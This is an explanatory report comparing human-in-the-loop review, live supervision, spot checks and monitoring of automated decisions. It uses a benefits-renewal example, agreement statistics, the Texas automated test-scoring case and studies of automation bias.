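# Human review, live supervision, spot checks and monitoring of automated decisions: what each can show about professional standards

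## The four arrangements and what each is asked to prove

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people check, supervise or follow up decisions made by software, such as whether to renew someone's prescription, grant them a loan or stop their benefit. When asked whether those decisions are good enough, the organisation running the software usually answers by describing who oversees it. For example, a caseworker may sign every file, a supervisor may watch the queue, or an auditor may check a sample each month. These arrangements support different claims about the software.

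Four arrangements for overseeing automated decisions cover most practice. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or change each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. In a *spot check*, a person examines a sample of decisions after the system has made them. *Post-deployment monitoring* tracks the whole system while it is in use, through its inputs, outputs, complaints, incidents and later outcomes.

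| Arrangement | Who acts first? | What share does a person see? | Before or after the decision takes effect? | What record remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The system proposes, but nothing happens until a person acts | All decisions | Before | The proposal, the final decision and the reviewer's name |
| Human on the loop | The system | In principle all, in practice what the screen brings forward | As it happens, or shortly before if there is a delay | Alerts and interventions |
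| Spot check | The system | A sample | After | A verdict on each sampled case |
| Post-deployment monitoring | The system | Totals and trends, few single cases | After | Counts and rates over time |

### One renewal under each arrangement

Imagine a system that decides 10,000 benefit renewals a month, about 500 each working day. One claimant has reported that her part-time job ended in March. The payroll data still lists the job, so the system wrongly puts her income over the limit and decides to stop the payment she needs for rent. Almost the same case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions. When income records conflict with what a person declared, the briefing recommends that the system alert a human operator and, if necessary, hand the case over,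 which is usually called escalation. Suppose this system does not escalate the case.

With a human in the loop, the software's decision to stop a benefit is only a draft, which a caseworker sees beside the evidence. If he reads the claimant's note about the job, he corrects the draft, and she never learns that anything went wrong. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a design of this kind for social benefits, in which the software extracts data, checks it against other systems and drafts a resolution, and an employee decides and signs. The file then holds the draft and the final decision, but it may not show how carefully the employee reviewed the case.

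With a human on the loop, the system stops the payment itself. A supervisor can see the day's 500 decisions on a screen and reverse any of them, but he has to notice this one first. If he doesn't reverse it, the log won't show whether he judged it sound or never noticed it, because both leave the same entry.

Under a spot check, the payment stops and the letter goes out. At the end of the month, a checker draws 200 of the 10,000 files at random, so the claimant's file has a one in fifty chance of being reviewed. If it is drawn, the agency can repay her, but only after she has gone weeks without money. Whether or not her file is drawn, the agency can use the 200 verdicts to estimate the errors in all 10,000.

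Under monitoring, her refusal adds one to the month's count of refusals. If the stale payroll data has affected many people at once, the count may rise enough for someone to look into it. If she appeals and wins, that adds one to a different count some months later. If she gives up, her case never appears in the figures as an error.

Real services mix these arrangements. RNZ (2025) reported that in April 2025 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development was planning to renew its Jobseeker benefit automatically, because the government meant to cut the benefit's term from a year to six months, which would roughly double the work of processing reapplications. Staff would still make any decision to decline. Parliament has since passed a law under which the ministry can approve an automated system to make "any decision" under specified provisions, with safeguards, according to the Otago Daily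 Times' *AI will help moderinse welfare system, Govt believes*. Under the 2025 plan, a wrongful refusal would have involved a member of staff, but a wrongful renewal would have been processed without one. An agency with that design could truthfully state that a person makes every refusal, which could easily lead listeners to think that a person makes every decision.

### What "in the loop" means, and to whom

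Actual usage is looser than the definitions above. Resaro's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a glossary entry from an AI assurance firm, applies the term to all four arrangements, covering people who review recommendations before action, people who watch live, and people who audit decisions and outcomes afterwards. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop further, from the first statement of requirements through to governance. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define human in the loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", which also describes a supervisor with a stop button.

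Part of the confusion over "human in the loop" comes from the phrase's history. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three separate fields. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies responses that help train the model. People now use the phrase with all three meanings at once.

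Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be made, the person is in the loop, which they compare to a gate. If the decision would be made anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop, which they compare to a switch. They point out that a well-known scale of automation treats this difference as just one more step. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the caseworker is off sick, a wrongful decision to stop a claimant's payments waits for approval at level five but takes effect at level six.

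Timing then divides the on-the-loop roles. A supervisor who watches live can still correct the current decision. Someone who reads daily logs or runs weekly audits can only change how the system behaves later, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight. Spot checks and post-deployment monitoring both belong in this class, provided that somebody acts on the findings. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the taxonomy and puts its own case, a system under periodic review, in the same class. Whether a check can still change the decision matters more than how soon it happens. If the agency held back every letter until a checker had reviewed the batch, Baum and Laux would class the check with live supervision despite the delay.

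Baum and Laux also conclude that oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, which many practitioners will find odd. They argue that overseeing a process means monitoring it and intervening from outside. A person whose signature the process requires is part of it, and so is not overseeing it in that role. Someone who clicks "approve" on every file without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the process. An overseer must also be prepared and able to reduce the risk substantially. One person may hold both roles, but Baum and Laux expect the signing role to erode the critical distance that overseeing needs, and they suggest that someone more independent look at patterns across cases.

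Official guidance often ranks the arrangements in the opposite order. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, treats oversight as a matter of degree. Oversight is strongest with a human in the loop, who keeps full control. A human over or on the loop monitors and can take over, while a human out of the loop exercises no oversight of the decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor instead focuses on the period when a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, which excludes most spot checks.

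Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify the arrangements in yet another way in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. Borrowing from computability theory, they treat the person as an oracle that the machine consults. A consultation is "real" only if the answer can alter the output, and halting the machine does not count. Their "human in the loop" category covers trivial monitoring (the person can only stop the machine), endpoint action (the person makes one real choice, at the end) and involved interaction (the person makes many real choices along the way). They expect the most from the set-ups with the most human input. If the caseworker has a screen with two buttons, approve and block, Chiodo and colleagues would class his role as trivial monitoring, which they equate with a limited kind of on-the-loop role. Baum and Laux would place him in the loop, because nothing leaves the office without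 his click.

Baum and Laux are right that a signature shows only that a person was present. Their larger thesis is weaker, because it depends on where the "process" begins and ends, and they concede that someone has to choose. If the process is the issuing of renewals, the caseworker is a component, but if it is the software that writes the drafts, the same caseworker stands outside it and corrects it, which is what they say an overseer does. Their causal test still holds despite this objection, and a reader can apply it to any brochure by asking what happens to the decision if the person does nothing.

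Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "loop" metaphor altogether when describing the decision systems now in use. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to the habit of mentioning a human to put a system in the best possible light. They argue that the metaphor confuses control loops with information loops. In a control loop, such as the one that steers a remotely operated robot, signals go from sensors to a controller and instructions go back to the motors, and a person can sit on that path. In an information loop, a person is kept informed, as when a colleague asks to be "kept in the loop", but normally does nothing. An agency that copies a manager into a daily report has put a human in an information loop, and can let the public imagine that it is a control loop. The paper is an argument about language, and the surveys and fieldwork that would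 show how people actually intervene are still only proposals, so it doesn't establish how common the abuse is. But it ends with two useful questions for anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop": what effect does the human have, and is there any work to show it?

### Stopping errors and knowing how many there are

Those two questions reflect the distinction between control and assurance. A control is a measure that prevents or corrects errors. Assurance is evidence that justifies confidence that a system meets a stated standard. The caseworker who saves the claimant's payment is a control, but his correction is poor evidence about the system, because reviewers miss errors and nobody knows how many similar ones he let through. The monthly spot check is a weak control, because every error it examines has already taken effect. It can still provide assurance, since a random sample and competent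 checkers will give a fair estimate of how many errors there are.

The other two arrangements, live supervision and monitoring, serve partly as controls and partly as evidence. A live supervisor is a control to the extent that he notices problems, and a log that records few problems is weak evidence that there were few to notice. Monitoring can lead to repairs that protect future claimants. As evidence, it is better at showing whether decisions have changed than whether they are good, since a refusal rate could stay flat for a year under a consistently good system or a consistently bad one.

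Organisations nevertheless tend to offer whichever arrangement they have as proof of quality. EDPS warns against this in its briefing, saying that human oversight should "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses, since an organisation that trusts its reviewers to catch everything may not test the software properly. The briefing's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch bad recommendations, but many oncologists lacked the time and tools to challenge them.

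The confusion matters in practice when an organisation wants to reduce human review. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move people on to the loop in time. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, looked forward to having enough confidence that "we can incrementally release the human". Six months in which reviewers changed very little would not by itself justify that confidence, because it could mean either that the system is good or that the reviewers stopped reading early on. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development at least requires proof beforehand. According to its *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard*, an automated process must meet the standard before the ministry implements it.

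### The same renewals in numbers

The serious error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong in a way that matters to the person affected. It includes wrongly stopped payments but not misspelt street names. If professionals working alone had a serious error rate of 2%, they would get 200 of the 10,000 renewals a month seriously wrong, and the system would need to match that. These figures, and all those below, are invented for illustration.

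Suppose the system alone gets 4% of decisions seriously wrong, or 400 a month, and a reviewer in the loop finds 240 of them. The catch rate, meaning the share of the system's errors that a reviewer finds, is 60%. The reviewer also changes 260 other decisions, of which 250 are changed trivially and 10 go from sound to seriously wrong. Claimants therefore receive 170 serious errors (160 that the reviewer missed and 10 that the reviewer introduced), a rate of 1.7%. The office as a whole makes serious errors less often than professionals working alone, but the system by itself makes them twice as often as those professionals do. An agency that published the 1.7% as proof of the software's quality would be crediting the software with the reviewer's corrections.

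The agency would not normally know the 60% catch rate either. It can use its log to calculate the override rate, which is the share of the system's decisions that a reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly. Here that is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Suppose the system had made 1,200 serious errors and the reviewer had still found only 240. The catch rate falls to 20% and 970 serious errors go out, but the override rate is still 5%. To tell these two months apart, the agency needs cases for which somebody already knows the right answer.

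The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the system and a professional reach the same decision, is just as easy to misuse. The reviewer let 95% of decisions through unchanged, but he had seen the system's answers first, so the figure doesn't show that he would have reached the same decisions on his own. Baum and Laux distinguish judgements that a person could have formed without the machine from judgements made partly from what the machine displays, and a click on "approve" doesn't show which kind the reviewer made. Simon McCallum, an AI expert at Victoria University of Wellington, raised a similar worry about the New Zealand plan, telling RNZ that after an automatic decision "the human won't think fresh".

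Blind review, in which the professional decides without seeing the system's answer, removes that problem, but a system can still score higher by repeating the professional's mistakes. Suppose that every renewal is either right or wrong to grant, and that the professional errs in 2% of cases. A flawless system would agree with the professional 98% of the time, while a system that made all the same mistakes and no others would agree 100% of the time.

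An agency can have all of these figures and still not know whether the system, deciding alone, would do at least as well as qualified people. It needs to know this before it removes the reviewer, and also before it relies on the system in cases the reviewer isn't really checking.

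## Defining the standard of qualified professionals

An agency that wants to show that its software decides renewals as well as qualified people do must define what that means before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose whichever definition the results happen to meet. A professional standard is the performance of qualified people deciding the same kind of cases under normal working conditions, but most of the terms in this definition need to be specified.

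### Whose performance, on which cases, counting which errors

Suppose the average caseworker in the benefits office makes serious errors in 2% of renewals, the best in 1%, and the weakest one the office would still keep on in 4%. (All figures about the office are again invented.) On 10,000 renewals a month, matching the best caseworker means making at most 100 serious errors, matching the average means at most 200, and matching the weakest means at most 400. A claim of "professional level" performance could mean any of these. The standard also depends on working conditions, since the same caseworker will make fewer errors with an hour for each file than with eight minutes.

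The mix of cases can mislead even more. Suppose nine renewals in ten are simple, and professionals make serious errors on 0.5% of the simple ones and 15.5% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 2%. A vendor tests its system only on simple renewals and finds an error rate of 1%. That looks twice as good as the professionals' 2%, but on simple renewals the professionals make half as many errors as the system.

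Then someone has to decide which errors count, and how heavily. Breast cancer screening can produce false alarms and missed cancers, and a radiologist can reduce one by accepting more of the other. A researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* said her group had suggested a false-positive rate of 5% to 12% for radiologists. A lower rate might mean that the radiologist is missing cancers, but 4% could be fine for someone who finds most of them, so the false-positive rate and the share of cancers found need to be judged together.

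Benefit renewals have the same problem. Imagine that professionals wrongly stop 50 payments a month and wrongly renew 150, while the system wrongly stops 150 and wrongly renews 50. Both make 200 errors. If the agency counts a wrongful stop as five times as bad as a wrongful renewal, the professionals' weighted total is 400 and the system's is 800. Choosing a weight of five means judging how much claimants' ability to pay rent matters relative to public money, which statistics can't settle. The agency must also decide how much worse than the professionals the system can be and still pass. This is the margin in a non-inferiority test.

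### Who says what the right answer was

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the right answer. Having one expert decide every test case costs the least, but that expert's mistakes are then counted as correct answers. The system might score differently against another expert's answers, and in some fields very differently.

A panel does better than a single expert but costs more. If three experts are each right 95% of the time on yes/no cases and err independently, their majority verdict is right in 99.3% of cases. But experts who trained in the same place, or who read the same misleading payroll record, will tend to make the same mistake, and then the majority adds little. When members settle their differences by discussion, the most senior member may decide the outcome. A panel also has to return an answer when the case has no clear one,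 so it should record its votes as well as its verdict, because a 2–1 split is weak evidence that anyone who answered differently was wrong.

Later outcomes provide a standard that does not depend on the experts' opinions. A payroll correction may show that a claimant had indeed lost her job, and a biopsy may show that a shadow was cancer. But these answers arrive late and only for some cases. A bank, for example, cannot learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Outcomes can also be a poor measure of whether a decision was sound. A caseworker who renews a payment on good evidence hasn't made an error just because the claimant's income jumped the following week.

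For most administrative decisions a panel is the best of the three, with outcomes as a check where they exist. The panel can have more time and more documents than a working caseworker, provided that it judges the caseworkers' decisions as well as the software's. If it judges only the software's, the agency will be comparing the software with ideal decisions without holding its staff to the same standard.

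### Why professionals disagree, and how to measure it

Professionals disagree partly because they make accidental errors, and partly because they see different things in the same evidence or use different thresholds when judging it. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues attribute some of the subjectivity in reading medical images to differences in human perception (*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*). Chest X-rays are the most common of these images, and their readers agree poorly with one another even when they follow standard guidelines.

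Texas has also published figures on the people who score written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers about 9.7 million answers from reading and writing tests, some of which two people scored separately. On one-point questions, where the student rewrites a sentence or two, the two scorers gave the same score in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the question. On two-point questions about a reading passage, they agreed in 68% to 84% of cases. Essays get a mark of 0 to 3 for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar, and the scorers agreed on these in 60% to 74% of cases. Agreement drops partly because there is more room for judgement, and partly because scorers with four marks to choose from will match less often than scorers with two.

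Those percentages are raw agreement, which flatters people who mostly give one answer. Suppose two caseworkers each decide the same 100 renewals without conferring:

| | Second caseworker grants | Second caseworker stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First caseworker grants** | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| **First caseworker stops** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The professionals agreed in 92 of 100 cases. But at least one of them wanted to stop the payment in 12 cases, and they agreed on only four of those.

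Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If both caseworkers granted 92% of files at random, without opening them, both would grant in 84.64% of cases (0.92 × 0.92) and both would stop in 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08). They would agree 85.28% of the time having read nothing. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

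kappa = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each caseworker had stopped half the payments and they had still agreed in 92 cases, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases, so an agency shouldn't compare kappas from two offices with very different refusal rates.

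For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A two-point difference between readers therefore counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

### Agreement is not correctness

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. If two professionals each judge 95% of yes/no cases correctly and their errors are independent, both are right in 90.25% of cases and both are wrong in 0.25%. They also agree when both are wrong, because each case has only one wrong answer, so they agree in 90.5% of cases overall.

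A system that copied the first professional's mistakes, like the one in the earlier renewals example, would always agree with her but be right only 95% of the time. A system that was right 99% of the time, with errors independent of hers, would agree with her in 94.1% of cases.

A rule that software must agree with a professional at least as often as a second professional does can also let through a worse system. If the professional is wrong in 5% of cases, and the software repeats all her mistakes and adds as many of its own, the software has twice her error rate. Yet it agrees with her in 95% of all cases, which is more often than her equally skilled colleague does.

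A panel can repair much of this without re-deciding every case. When two sides disagree on a yes/no case, exactly one of them is wrong, so a panel that settles the disagreements can tell which side errs more often and by how much. To learn how often each side errs, the panel must also review a random sample of the cases on which they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

### Essay scoring, where the standard is written down

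Automated essay scoring is one of the few fields with a widely used written standard for comparing software with people. An essay-scoring engine learns from answers that people have scored and tries to predict the score a person would give. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) lists the evidence that should support such an engine. The engine's scores should agree with human scores, relate to independent measures, and generalize across tasks and test forms. The engine should also suit the purpose of the test, and the consequences of using it should be acceptable for the whole population and for groups within it.

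In practice the numbers have travelled further than the rest. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the three rules that testing bodies commonly take from the framework:

- Weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70. The reasoning is that a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to about half the variation in scores (0.7 squared is 0.49).
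- Weighted kappa between machine and human should fall less than 0.10 below the figure for two humans.
- The average machine score should lie within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

The second rule builds human disagreement into the standard. This is sensible, because nobody can expect software to match people more closely than the task allows, but it also lowers the standard where readers are careless.

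Casabianca and colleagues, who work mostly at the testing organisation ETS, study an alternative that avoids this. They define an answer's "true score" as the average it would receive from a great many human raters, and measure how well the machine predicts it. To do this, they divide the machine's mean squared error by the variance of the true scores and subtract the result from 1. A perfect predictor gets 1, and one that gives every answer the average score gets 0. On one test question the usual statistics looked excellent, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but the new measure was only 0.25. However, the measure requires several human ratings of the same answers and has no accepted pass mark yet.

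The true score also explains how a machine can agree with a person more closely than another person does. On the question that Casabianca and colleagues examined most closely, two human ratings correlated at 0.82, while the machine's correlation with the true score was 0.99. By their formula, the machine's correlation with a single human must have been about 0.90. Both people's ratings contain random variation, but the machine's contain hardly any, so the machine agrees with each person more closely than they agree with each other. This consistency is a real merit, but it doesn't protect against a prejudice that most raters share, because a shared prejudice is part of their average.

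### Texas puts the standard to work

Texas began using an automated engine to score written STAAR answers in December 2023. After a redesign, the tests had six to seven times as many of these answers, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported, and the state's education agency estimated that scoring them all by hand would cost $15 million to $20 million more a year. The agency measured the engine against professional scorers rather than the students' own teachers. These scorers were trained and had four-year degrees, and many were temporary staff, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026).

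The engine scores every answer, and the agency then sends at least a quarter to people, whose scores replace the engine's. It sends about 10% at random and the others because the engine has low confidence in its score or has detected something unusual, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. The review is blind, since the human scorers don't see the engine's score. In spring 2024, people scored 28% of the reading and writing answers.

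The agency judged the results by the thresholds from Williamson and colleagues, plus a rule that the engine's exact agreement should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human figure. Every question passed in the random sample. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score in 87.1% of cases, while two human readers matched each other in 84.8%. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had settled some of the final scores, whereas the human figure compares two ordinary readers. On one tenth-grade question, agreement was 79.5% for the engine and 84.1% for the human readers, which passed because the gap was within the 5.25-point limit.

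Essays were harder to judge. A student's reported mark is the sum of two readers' marks, so a 2 and a 3 for ideas make 5 out of 6, and nobody has to decide which reader was right. The engine matched the reported mark exactly in 49% to 61% of cases, depending on the grade and on whether it was marking ideas or conventions, and differed by two points or more in 7% to 13%. The Texas Education Agency had no equivalent figure for human readers on these sums, so it relied on weighted kappa and the difference in averages.

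The choice of cases also affected the agreement figures here. The answers the agency received for retraining the engine were mostly ones on which both readers agreed, which made human agreement look falsely high. The agency noticed this and used the full random sample for short answers instead. It also excluded from the comparison all answers that the engine or a person had marked with a special code. These included the roughly 10% of essays that the engine automatically scored zero with no human check, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or copied the passage. Many of these essays must have deserved a zero, but the agreement figures can't be used to confirm that.

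Teachers and school districts objected early. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that about eight in ten English II answers scored zero in the first automated round, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. The agency replied that many students in the autumn round were retaking a test they had failed. A fair comparison would have required people to score the same autumn answers. In spring 2024, the engine's average scores were close to the human averages on every question, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, which is evidence against a general bias towards low marks.

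Human rescoring did, however, raise many individual scores. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that Dallas sent 5,420 tests for human rescoring in 2025 and 35% came back higher. Of about 450 third-grade tests, 85% went up, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. At one high school, seven students went from failing English to passing.

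None of these percentages is an error rate. Districts choose which tests to send, and they pay $50 for each score that doesn't change, so they send the ones with suspicious scores. Review can raise a score but never lower it. If a second reader disagreed with the first on 30% of essays and scored half of those higher, then 15% of any random batch would get higher scores on review even if humans had done all the original scoring.

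In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Fifteenth Court of Appeals rejected a challenge by 33 districts and wrote that a rescore can show whether machine and human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" The court is correct, but its argument applies equally to the state's evidence, which is largely agreement between machine and human. The solution is to have a panel score a random sample afresh, without knowing which marks came from the engine.

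Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, counted 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026, about 21% of requests, down from 28% in a count made partway through the 2025 reviews. Computers had originally given 58% of the scores that rose, and people 42%. Because people score only about a quarter of all answers, their scores were more likely to be raised. This undermines the idea that rescoring exposes a fault peculiar to machines, though it doesn't prove that people are worse scorers, because the engine passes them the difficult answers.

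Texas will keep the same mix of machine and human scoring when new tests replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*. The appeals process will change, however. Under the new law, described in the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the agency must automatically rescore written answers in reading and language arts whenever one more point would lift the student to the next performance level. This directs human effort to the cases where a small disagreement matters most, and districts no longer have to risk the fee to have those answers rescored.

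### The legal standard of care

The Texas judges were deciding whether the education commissioner had acted within the law. They noted that the districts had brought no expert testimony against the engine, and they left the state's advisory panel to judge whether the tests were valid. An organisation can therefore win such a case without having measured its error rate.

A professional standard differs in the same way from the *standard of care* in negligence law. Broadly, in common-law countries, a professional must use the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession. This is a minimum, and a court applies it case by case to how the professional acted. A doctor who examines a patient properly and reaches a reasonable but wrong diagnosis may well have met the standard, while a doctor who guesses correctly has not, though the patient may have no harm to sue over.

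An error rate counts wrong results over many cases without showing whether any of them was negligent. An office could make 200 serious errors a month without negligence if they all came from hard files that a careful caseworker might misread. A system could make only 100, but a few of them might be errors no competent caseworker would make, such as stopping a payment because the claimant shares a name with someone who has died. The agency could still be found negligent in those few cases, despite the lower total. A low error rate is therefore not proof of due care, nor is a clean legal record proof of accuracy.

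### Match the average professional, or beat it?

The case for accepting average professional performance as the standard starts from what people get today. If a system makes serious errors no more often than the caseworkers it replaces, claimants as a whole lose no accuracy and may get decisions much faster. In Texas, the Harvard psychometrician Andrew Ho testified that automated scoring saves time and money and does better than a second human reader would. Sarah Walker, an English teacher who dislikes the scoring engine, told The Austin Chronicle that she would still rather see the money go to classrooms than to paid readers.

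Others hold software to a stricter standard. A former Texas scorer told the same paper that if the engine undervalues one student's unusual writing, "it's one time too many". That can't serve as a standard, because no human scorer could meet it either. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, made the better objection that small differences in scoring can decide whether a student passes or whether the state intervenes in a district. An average can hide those differences.

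Software also tends to repeat its mistakes, so its errors can be concentrated in one group of claimants. Suppose caseworkers and the system each make 200 serious errors a month, an overall rate of 2%. The caseworkers' errors will usually be scattered, but the system's all fall on the 400 claimants who have just left a job and whose payroll records are out of date. The system then matches the average professional overall but is wrong half the time for those 400 people. An agency that adopts the average as its standard should therefore apply it to each sizeable group of claimants as well as to the total.

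It should also check that professionals working alone are the right comparison. In the earlier example, a weak system and a human reviewer together produced 170 serious errors a month. If the vendor improved the software until it made 200 on its own, it would match professionals working alone, but removing the reviewer would still mean 30 more claimants a month with a seriously wrong decision.

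## Reviewing every decision before it takes effect

When a caseworker must approve every renewal before the letter goes out, the agency has to decide what he sees and in what order, how long he has, what he may refuse and what to log. Two offices can truthfully say that a person reviews every decision and still differ on all of these.

The reviewer needs at least the claimant's declaration, the payroll record, the rule the system applied and the decision it proposes. If the screen shows only the proposal and a summary written by the software, the reviewer can catch only the errors visible in the summary. Even a careful reviewer would miss the claimant's note about her lost job if the summary left it out.

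Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, think this problem is fatal for systems built on large language models. When a narrow tool gives a police officer a risk score, the officer adds context that the tool lacks. When a language model writes a whole analysis, the officer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out, which is the work the software was meant to save. They conclude that an organisation can't have both the full saving and meaningful review. That conclusion is too strong for some files, since a caseworker can check a quoted income figure against the payroll record in seconds without deciding the whole case again. But it holds for omissions, because the caseworker has no quick way to find what the draft leaves out.

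Time is easy to calculate and often missing from descriptions of oversight. Suppose a proper check takes eight minutes. At 500 renewals a day, the office needs about 67 hours of reviewing, or nine full-time caseworkers. If it employs one, he has 54 seconds per file. (All figures about the benefits office are still invented.)

The reviewer must also be free to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written justification and a manager's consent, a tired reviewer will be tempted to approve. The log should record the draft, the evidence on the screen, the times at which he opened and closed the file, the final decision and his reason for any change. If he approved the file after four seconds, he didn't read it. A longer time, such as eight minutes, is weak evidence that he did, since he may have been on the phone.

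### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. Experienced physicians show it too. In earlier research on mammograms cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), they failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

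In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
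|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with bad suggestions. The experimenters made up the suggestions, and three in ten were wrong, which is more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. The experiment compared how readers did with good and bad suggestions, so it doesn't show how the same readers would have done without any.

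In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later, the readers judged the same cases with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

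However, the readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy cases where it had raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided. The false marks didn't mislead them, but they were apparently reassured when the AI marked nothing. Marks also made reading slower. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. There were only ten readers, and all of them did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI could have changed between rounds. If the result carries over to benefits, claimants will be most at risk when a screen that highlights doubtful payroll entries highlights nothing.

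False alarms mislead some people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some with a false AI finding. The inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

How far people defer to a decision may also depend on whether they are told it came from a person or an AI. In the randomised experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, teachers corrected deliberately wrong scores on identical student work, with each score labelled as coming from a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if it was labelled as AI than if it was labelled as human. When the score was too lenient,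 the label made no detectable difference. This should worry an agency whose system wrongly stops payments, because a wrongful stop is a harsh error.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgement. A caseworker who reads "stop payment" at the top of the screen may read the evidence as a case for stopping. The obvious remedy, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to hide the system's proposal until he has recorded his own decision.

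This kind of review didn't work in a trial published in November 2026. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its answers to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

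Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI alone would have. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the decide-first group had done before seeing the AI's answers. That group's unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly over the session, so some of its members must have switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

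In the last block, 52% of final answers were right among participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer, against 65% among those who saw it first. The AI was wrong on every recording in that block and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the shares of AI errors that participants caught. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly. Participants' confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves first.

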